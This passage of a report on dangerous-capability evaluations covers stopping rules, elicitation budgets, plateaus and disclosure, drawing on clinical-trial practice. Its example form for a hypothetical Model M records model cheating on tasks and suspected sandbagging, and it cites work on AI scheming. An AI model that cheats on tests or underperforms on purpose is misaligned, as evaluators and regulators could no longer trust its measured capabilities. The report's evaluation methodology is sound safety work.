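The evaluator should choose the number of runs in advance, or stop when the interval reaches a chosen width. Checking after every batch and stopping the first time the interval excludes the threshold makes a wrong verdict more likely, because each check adds a chance of error. The FDA warns about this in its 2019 guidance on adaptive trials. If a trial is tested halfway through and again at the end, each time at the conventional one-sided level of 2.5%, the overall chance of a false positive is more than 2.5%. Trial statisticians therefore require stronger evidence at the earlier tests, and evaluators could do the same.

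Under this target, the evaluator can stop even if the model would clearly do better with a larger computing budget, because the budget is part of the method. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take people about 2 hours when each attempt is limited to 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take people about 14 hours when the limit is 50 million. Both figures can be accurate estimates of fixed-method targets, although the first would badly mislead a reader interested in well-funded attackers.

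### Known methods: stop when the list runs out or the gains cannot reach the threshold

For a dated target, the evaluator can stop after testing every known method within the budget. If there are too many methods to test, the evaluator can stop earlier after showing that the remaining ones are very unlikely to add enough to matter.

Suppose successive improvements to Model N's prompt raise its best score from 20% to 31%, 37% and 40%, all measured on tasks the evaluator did not use to develop the prompts. The gains are 11, 6 and 3 points, so each is about half the previous one. If they keep halving, the remaining gains will total 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + ... = 3 points, and the score will approach 43%. That is below the 50% threshold, so further work on prompts looks futile.

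More generally, if the best score is s, the last gain was g, and each later gain is a fraction r of the one before, the limit is

s + g × r / (1 − r)

With s = 40 and g = 3, the limit reaches 50% when r is 10/13, or about 77%. The verdict therefore holds even if each gain is somewhat more than half the previous one, but only two ratios support the assumption that gains halve.

The extrapolation can fail when evaluators try a different kind of method. If fine-tuning on solved intrusions raised Model N's score to 55%, the earlier gains would not have predicted this, because they measured only the effect of improving prompts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared agent programs on GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that changing the program shifted the same model's score by up to 28 points. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other AI models wrote agent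 software for GPT-5.4-mini. With the best of this software, GPT-5.4-mini outperformed the larger GPT-5.4, which had no agent software, on all four benchmarks.

Such jumps do not always occur. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* finds that recent Claude and Gemini models score only 2 to 4 points higher on software tasks with their developers' own setups than with public agent software. But these models already solve about three quarters of the tasks, so they have less room to improve than a model that solves 40%. A sensible precaution is to test at least one method of every known kind (prompts, tools, agent software, larger budgets and further training) and extrapolate only within a kind.

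### When a plateau is real

The assumption that each gain will be half the previous one is least safe when the gains come from extra computing. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. AISI says a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At the same rate, a model at 40% would pass a 50% threshold after two more doublings.

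An evaluator who raises the budget in equal steps can easily miss this. At 5.4 points per doubling, raising the budget from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds 5.4 points, the next 10 million adds 3.2, and the next 2.2. The curve seems to be levelling off, yet raising the budget from 40 million to 80 million would add another 5.4 points. The evaluator should therefore measure gains per doubling.

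*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this type. It divides the gain from the last doubling of tokens by log₁₀ 2 and describes growth as weak if the result is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Growth is therefore weak if the last doubling adds less than about 0.3 points. If Model N's score rose from 38% to 40% in its last doubling, growth would be 6.6 points per tenfold increase, and the evaluator should not call it a plateau. The paper uses the rule to describe curves and does not propose it as a test for stopping.

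By this standard, all ten models they examined on a set of 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* likewise found no plateau in longer simulated attacks. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, all six models levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, but letting them answer repeatedly and counting the best answer still raised performance by about 14 points. A plateau in tokens is therefore weak evidence about how another change of method would affect performance.

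The test setup can also create a false plateau, for example by limiting the number of steps or handling long records poorly. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applied lower spending limits to completed runs to calculate how many successes each limit would have cut off. DeepSeek v4 Pro's original runs had a low spending limit, so although the model appeared to gain almost nothing on hacking tasks from a larger budget, the data could not show what spending beyond that limit would have achieved.

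Other plateaus look more convincing. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely improved the performance of a model identified only as Model E on hacking tasks, apparently because it spent the extra tokens unproductively. This is a good reason to stop raising Model E's token budget with that agent software, but a weaker reason to stop trying other software, which might help the model use its tokens better.

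Ortega-Villa and colleagues also ask whether a negative result would be informative, a question that applies here. The investigators in ACTIV-4B, a COVID-19 trial, expected 4% to 8% of untreated patients to die or have another serious event. After 558 patients had started treatment, there had been only five such events across all four groups. The trial stopped because it could not show whether the treatments worked, so its result was not evidence that they failed. By contrast, a trial of the HIV vaccine AIDSVAX in more than 5,000 people gave an informative negative result, with an efficacy of only 6%.

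A capability test with too small a budget resembles ACTIV-4B. AISI estimates that one of its simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator would therefore learn almost nothing about a model from its failure at 2.5 million tokens. AISI also finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. It is using such results to work out "minimum informative budgets". Evaluators could use this relationship to check a budget before a test begins, although it varies considerably between tasks.

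AISI also describes a way to choose a budget by cost per success, a measure proposed by the security company Irregular. For each of several budgets, the evaluator divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The cost per success falls as attempts get enough time to finish, then rises as attempts that will fail anyway use up more money. Stopping at the budget with the lowest cost per success suits an evaluator interested in attackers who want cheap successes, but an attacker who badly wants to get into one network may pay far more.

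### Any method: no run of failures is enough

Suppose an evaluator draws 30 methods at random from a large pool, and every one leaves the model below the threshold. If a share q of the pool would raise the model above the threshold, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − q)^30. This falls to 5% when q is about 10%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that at most about a tenth of the pool would raise the model above the threshold.

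An attacker who draws 20 more methods could then have up to a 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88% chance of finding one that works. The evaluator would need about 1,170 failures in a row to lower this bound to 5%. If the attacker tries as many new methods as the evaluator did, the bound is about 95%, regardless of the number of methods.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that inventions are random draws from an existing pool. Researchers learn from the methods that failed and combine ideas that earlier evaluators did not have. *ReCreate* describes human-designed agent software as an incomplete sample from a vast design space. If the evaluator chose the 30 most promising methods, their failure is stronger evidence than the failure of 30 random ones. That evidence applies to known methods, which matter for a dated target, but it puts no limit on what someone may invent next year.

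The evaluator therefore needs an argument from outside the test results to stop with a verdict of "below". *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that developers usually cite capability tests to argue that a model can't do something, but could in theory argue from an understanding of the system itself. For instance, a researcher might show that a model lacks information the task requires and has no way to obtain it. Nobody can yet make such an argument for general hacking ability.

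The alternative is to stop testing and act as if the capability were present. A developer can do this gradually with a safety buffer. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers set these buffers because they cannot run evaluations constantly, and a model could cross a threshold between tests. They express a buffer as an amount of effective compute or a number of months, and look for test results that indicate the model is still that far from the threshold. A margin for future elicitation methods is the same kind of buffer, measured in percentage points.

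### What another round is worth

The evaluator can compare the cost of more testing with its chance of changing the decision. Let c be the cost of another round, q the chance that it correctly changes the decision, and L the loss that the change would avoid. Another round is worth running if

q × L > c

Suppose a round costs $20,000 and withholding safeguards from a dangerous model would cause an average loss of $5 million. Another round is then worthwhile if it has more than a 0.4% chance of revealing the danger, so a futility boundary of 20%, as in trials, would be 50 times too high. These figures are invented, but real computing costs can be modest. AISI's hacking runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, so 323 of them would cost about $3,200. Engineers' time will often cost more than the computing.

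Delay can cost even more. If another round postponed a release by a week and the developer lost $1 million, the round would need a chance of more than 20% to pay for itself. The developer bears most of that cost, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a successful attack. A developer that counts only its own losses will stop testing sooner than a regulator would want.

Another round of testing also has little value if it is unlikely to detect the danger. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the result of testing as the highest level of danger detected, which is a lower bound on the true level. In one of its illustrations, a set of tests has just under a 10% chance of never detecting that a model has crossed a danger threshold. If the tests become much less sensitive a little above the threshold, that chance rises to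 about 40%. Money would often be better spent on building more sensitive tests than on repeating these.

The value of information also depends on the target. Suppose Model N's evaluator has tested four prompts, which scored 20%, 31%, 37% and 40%, and has run the best one 369 times, giving an interval of 35% to 45%. The evaluator has not tried fine-tuning, a known method that is within budget.

| Target | Verdict at a threshold of 50% | Value of another round |
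|---|---|---|
| Fixed-method (the four prompts) | Below, so stop | Almost none, because the interval excludes the threshold |
| Dated (all known methods within budget) | Not yet known, so test fine-tuning | Possibly high, because fine-tuning could add more than 10 points |
| Any-method | Tests cannot establish "below" | Some, because a success would show "above", unless the developer will add safeguards anyway |

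If fine-tuning then scored 38% and no other known method remained, the evaluator could stop with a verdict of "below" for the dated target too. The any-method verdict would not change. If the developer had already decided to add full safeguards, more testing could not change that decision, so the evaluator could stop immediately, whatever the target.

### Stopping early because the score is high

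Under all three targets, the evaluator can stop as soon as a method that the target allows produces a valid score clearly above the threshold, because the remaining methods cannot change the verdict. If the evaluator found that method through a long search, they should confirm the result on new tasks, as they should for any method chosen for its high score.

Deciding when to stop is sometimes easy with recent models. In May 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. An evaluator whose threshold was 50% on those tasks would not have needed a higher token limit or better agent software.

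The FDA and ICH warn that trials that stop early for success tend to overestimate the effect, because they stop when the data happen to look extreme, and that they collect less information about safety. A capability test that stops at the first high score has the same weaknesses. The evaluator may be able to conclude safely that the model is above the threshold, but the score is a poor estimate of how far above. If the developer has a second, higher threshold for stronger safeguards, the evaluator has to keep testing.

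### Choosing a narrow target to finish sooner

These rules give evaluators a reason to choose a narrow target, especially when a developer is in a hurry to release a model. Model N's evaluator could get a verdict of "below" from 93 runs of one prompt, while a dated target would require more methods and an any-method target might never permit that verdict.

Bova and colleagues describe pressures that would encourage this. Under competition, developers spend more on releasing models quickly, which leaves less for building tests. They also warn of motivated reasoning, in which a developer facing a deadline dismisses early signs of danger as false alarms and then looks for evidence to justify the dismissal.

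Companies' written policies do not always prevent narrow testing. Stelling and colleagues graded one framework that listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use but did not explain why these would match the efforts of likely attackers. An evaluator could use all three techniques briefly, stop, and still appear to have followed the framework.

A stated target shows readers how narrowly the evaluator chose to test. If the result is reported as "below 50% with one prompt", readers know to ask about other prompts. Without a stated target, the evaluator can run the same test and report that "the model lacks the capability", without revealing that they tried only one prompt. Requiring a target therefore doesn't create the incentive to test narrowly, but it makes the result harder to misrepresent.

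Making the target visible is of limited use if nobody can reject a badly chosen one. A regulator could require the developer to justify the target in terms of the people, access and time period that matter for the decision. It could reject a fixed list of methods for a model whose users can choose their own. It could also approve the stopping rule before testing begins.

ICH generally recommends that futility rules be nonbinding, so that a committee can continue a trial after it crosses the futility boundary if other evidence justifies it. A capability evaluator should have the same freedom to continue. But stopping before the rule allows should require the regulator's agreement, because a developer under pressure is most likely to err by stopping too early.

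## Recording the claim and revising it as methods improve

A regulator can approve a target and a stopping rule in advance only if the developer has written them down. Section A.6 of ICH E9(R1) sets out what to record for clinical trials. Most of it also applies to capability tests, but the rules on changing an estimand need some adjustment because new elicitation methods keep appearing.

### What ICH wants in writing

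Before the trial, the planners specify the primary estimand in the protocol, the document that describes how the trial will run, and choose the main estimator and a suitable sensitivity analysis. They do the same for any secondary estimand likely to support a regulatory decision, but not for every exploratory question. ICH says the planners should describe the method of analysis in enough detail for a third party to replicate it precisely.

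After the trial, the investigators label each analysis as planned in advance, added while the trial was blinded, or post hoc. Blinding keeps people from knowing which patients received which treatment, so an analysis added during that period is less likely to favour a preferred result. In a capability test, the nearest counterpart to the blinded period is the time before the evaluator has seen any scores on the evaluation tasks.

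The investigators also report the number and timing of each intercurrent event in each treatment group. Timing is also informative in capability tests, because a refusal in the first minute gives no evidence about the model's skill, whereas cheating in the fifth hour may mean the model had run out of legitimate approaches.

ICH warns that changing the estimand during a trial can reduce the trial's credibility, and says such a change should usually go through a formal protocol amendment. When an unforeseen intercurrent event occurs, investigators have to discuss how their response affects the estimand as well as the analysis. Suppose a hosting company compresses a model's weights halfway through a test. If the evaluator repeats the affected runs on the uncompressed model, the estimand stays the same. Keeping those runs would make the compressed model part of the target, which requires an amendment.

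NAAIMES, the international network of evaluation institutes, recommends preregistration, which it defines as approving the experiments and draft reports of results before starting work with the model. A draft report with blanks for the numbers makes it harder for evaluators to change the question after seeing the results.

### A completed form for Model M

The proposed form below is based on ICH's rules and assumes that the developer will offer Model M only through an interface. The results are invented and differ from those in earlier examples. The developer completes the first part on 1 November 2026, before testing.

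| Entry | Plan |
|---|---|
| Decision | Add safeguards before release unless the verdict is "below 40%" |
| Model version | Final weights of 1 November 2026, uncompressed, without external filters |
| Scope of methods | Every method that a team of ten cybersecurity professionals could know by 15 May 2027 and use through the interface, without fine-tuning |
| Budget | $500 per task, covering all ten attempts |
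| Tasks | Intrusions into simulated company networks of 10 to 50 machines, with two, three or four exploits in sequence and no published solution |
| Score | Success if at least one of ten independent attempts copies an administrator's file within six hours |
| Refusals | Target is performance without refusals, so all attempts use a copy with further training to stop them |
| Cheating | Target is performance without the flaw, so the evaluator repairs it and repeats the attempt once |
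| Time or cost limit reached | Failure |
| Tool failures and crashes | Repeat the attempt, unless the model caused the problem, in which case the result stands or the crash counts as a failure |
| Suspected sandbagging | Target is performance if the model were trying, and the report describes any evidence that it was not |
| Summary | Average success rate, with equal weight for each sequence length |
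| Estimator | Choose the best method on 150 tuning tasks, then score it on 324 evaluation tasks that use different networks |
| Sensitivity analysis | Find how many failures would have to hide real ability to change the verdict |
| Stopping rule | Search until every permitted kind of method has had a trial and further gains within each kind look smaller than 1 point, then run the evaluation tasks once |
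| Rule for the verdict | "Below" only if the upper 95% confidence limit, plus an allowance for other methods, is under 40% |

The evaluator completes the second part after the test.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Dates | Runs from 2 to 27 November 2026, using methods known on 1 November |
| Methods tried | 14: six prompts, four sets of tools and four agent programs |
| Events in 3,240 attempts | 26 involved cheating, mostly in the last two hours. Tools failed in 14 and the server crashed in nine, at no particular time. The model caused two of the crashes. |
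| Refusals by the original model | 49 of 324 tasks, always within ten minutes |
| Estimate | 81 of 324 tasks, or 25%, with a 95% interval of 20% to 30% |
| Success by number of exploits | Two: 42%. Three: 23%. Four: 10%. |
| Allowance | 5 points, for known methods that the search missed and new ones found by 15 May 2027 |
| Verdict | Below 40%, because 30% plus 5 points is 35% |
| Assumptions | The allowance is large enough. Fewer than 17 of the 243 failed tasks hide real ability. The monitor found nearly all the cheating. Training away refusals did not change the model's hacking skill. |
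| Post hoc analysis | Single attempts succeeded 9% of the time |
| Expiry | 1 May 2027, or earlier if a trigger occurs |

The 5-point allowance is the weakest entry because it is a forecast, while the other numbers come from runs that someone could repeat. The developer could base the forecast on past gains from new methods. The verdict would stay the same with an allowance of up to about 10 points, so reviewers don't have to agree on the exact figure.

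### When a better method appears

Suppose that in February 2027 someone invents and publishes an agent program that costs $200 per task. With it, Model M solves 33% of 324 new tasks, with an interval of 28% to 38%. The implications for a claim made in November depend on the claim's target.

| Target | Claim made in November | Status after the February result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-method | The 14 listed methods solve at most 30% | Still true, because the new program raises a new question |
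| Dated, 1 November 2026 | The methods known on that date solve at most 30% | Still true but stale |
| Dated, 15 May 2027 | The methods known by then will solve less than 40% | Not refuted, but no longer supported |
| Any-method | No method can solve more than 30% | Probably wrong, and wrong from the start |

The third row applies to Model M. Because its target date is in the future, the February program falls within the target. The new result is 8 points above the November estimate, so the 5-point allowance was probably too small. The upper limit is now 38%, and adding another 5 points for methods found by May gives 43%, so the developer can no longer report "below".

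If the program had already been public on 1 November, the evaluator's search would have missed a known method, and a claim dated 1 November would have been wrong from the start rather than outdated. A reader can tell these cases apart only if the report dates the claim and somebody can establish when the method became known. That may be difficult if attackers kept the method secret.

A new method can also appear during testing. If the target is a fixed list of methods, adding the new one requires an amendment, and the report should still give the result for the original list. If the target is a dated target that covers the new method, or an any-method target, the evaluator only has to extend the search. If the evaluator has already seen the evaluation scores, the new analysis is post hoc and needs tasks that the earlier search did not use.

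ICH's caution about amendments should apply more strongly to changes that narrow the target than to changes that widen it, because a developer who removes a method after seeing it score 45% is hiding a danger. Adding a method that raises the score corrects an underestimate, although the developer still needs to record the change in the report.

### Expiry dates and triggers for retesting

Model M's claim expires on the date of the developer's next review. Any of these events would end the claim sooner:

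- A new method raises the success rate of Model M, or of a similar model, by more than 5 points.
- A method that used to cost more than $500 per task becomes cheap enough to fall within the budget.
- The developer starts offering fine-tuning, or someone steals the weights.
- The developer changes the weights or the way it hosts the model.
- Reviewers find that 17 or more of the failures probably hid real ability.

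After a trigger, the developer can retest or act as though the model had reached 40%. To retest, the evaluator can first try the new method on the tuning tasks, then run a full evaluation only if the gain could change the verdict. Full evaluations need unused tasks, so the evaluator should keep some in reserve. NAAIMES points out that keeping questions or answers private also reduces the risk that later models train on them.

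Automatic expiry makes the developer responsible for renewing the claim. Without it, "below 40%" could stay in a safety report for years because nobody had a reason to remove it.

### What current reports leave out

*Frontier Lag* provides the largest count of what academic evaluations disclose. The audit searched a database of research papers for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 papers passed its preregistered test for inclusion. They cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. According to the September 2026 version:

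- 18.4% of the papers with full text available state when the evaluation took place.
- 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was on or off. In abstracts, the figure is 2.2%.
- An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

A reader who doesn't know the date of a test cannot tell which elicitation methods were available. More than four fifths of these papers therefore lack information that a dated claim needs. Losses from omitted settings can also compound. *Frontier Lag* illustrates this with a test that retains 90% of a model's performance on each of nine settings, which leaves only 39% overall if the losses are independent (0.9^9 ≈ 0.39). The paper acknowledges that assuming independence is a simplification.

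The audit also compared the tested models with the best public model at the time of testing, using an index of general capability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure is less certain than the disclosure rates, because the audit had to estimate the test date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model included in the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The audit did not rerun any evaluations, so it can't show how many conclusions would change with a better model or method.

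Few of these papers are about dangerous-capability evaluations, and developers' own reports are more relevant to those. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers disclosed about elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned", though these developers may have used elicitation methods without reporting them. All eight have since released newer models.

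Even the three fuller reports varied in detail. Anthropic reported the best of five attempts on long virology questions, and reported testing model versions trained to be helpful without refusing. Google DeepMind gave time limits for its machine-learning tasks, such as 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. OpenAI listed further training, agent software and prompting as techniques, but did not specify in its GPT-5 report which evaluations used each one. A reader therefore could not use that list to complete the "methods tried" entry for any single OpenAI test.

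Government guidance could make such omissions less common. NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In early December, NIST's AI centre listed no final version among its updates, but it did list the newer draft on uplift studies, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

Several practices in AI 800-2 match entries in the form. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's recommendations to define objectives, document test settings, quantify uncertainty, consider reporting results for individual questions, and qualify claims. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the Princeton researchers want NIST to make it a prerequisite for serious safety evaluation. When they examined transcripts from a customer-service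 test, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which accuracy scores alone would not have revealed.

The Box Commons, an organisation that promotes safety standards for AI agents, says in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that NIST's draft has no counterpart to the expiry entry. It objects that the draft treats evaluation as a one-time event and does not discuss how often to repeat a test or what should trigger a new one. The draft does cover stopping conditions for agents, but these determine when a model's attempt at a task ends rather than when the evaluator stops looking for better methods.

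### Would full disclosure help attackers?

Publishing every elicitation method could make a model more dangerous. If an evaluator published better agent software, it could help a hobbyist as much as the software the specialists released in the earlier example. The report would then have increased the quantity it was meant to estimate.

This is a good reason to withhold the software and prompts, but a poor one for withholding the target. An attacker learns little from the date, the budget or the definition of success. A public report on Model M could state:

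> The evaluator tried 14 methods known on 1 November 2026: six prompts, four sets of tools and four agent programs. Each cost at most $500 per task. Nine were already public. A confidential annex describes all 14, and an independent reviewer has read it.

The report should give only the best score, because attackers could use a score for each method to choose which approach to copy. The reviewer can see the other scores and judge whether the search was thorough and whether the developer left out an obvious method. Some transcripts will also have to stay confidential, because attackers could use the transcript of a successful intrusion to repeat it.

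The developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the annex so that it can later show it has not rewritten the text. The hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file, and changing a single word would almost certainly produce a different string. A regulator who receives the annex a year later can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. The annex should include some random text so that outsiders cannot check guesses about its contents against the hash.

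Readers still have to trust the reviewer, and the choice of reviewer matters most when many of the methods are secret. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), accepts that disclosure norms will vary but says evaluators should share enough about how they ran an evaluation for others to interpret it accurately. By that standard, a developer can keep its agent software secret but not its budget, because a score of 25% means something different at $5 per task than at $500.

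Governments sometimes withhold much more than methods. On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Keeping the metrics secret is hard to justify as protection against attackers, and it would prevent the public from knowing what a model had passed.
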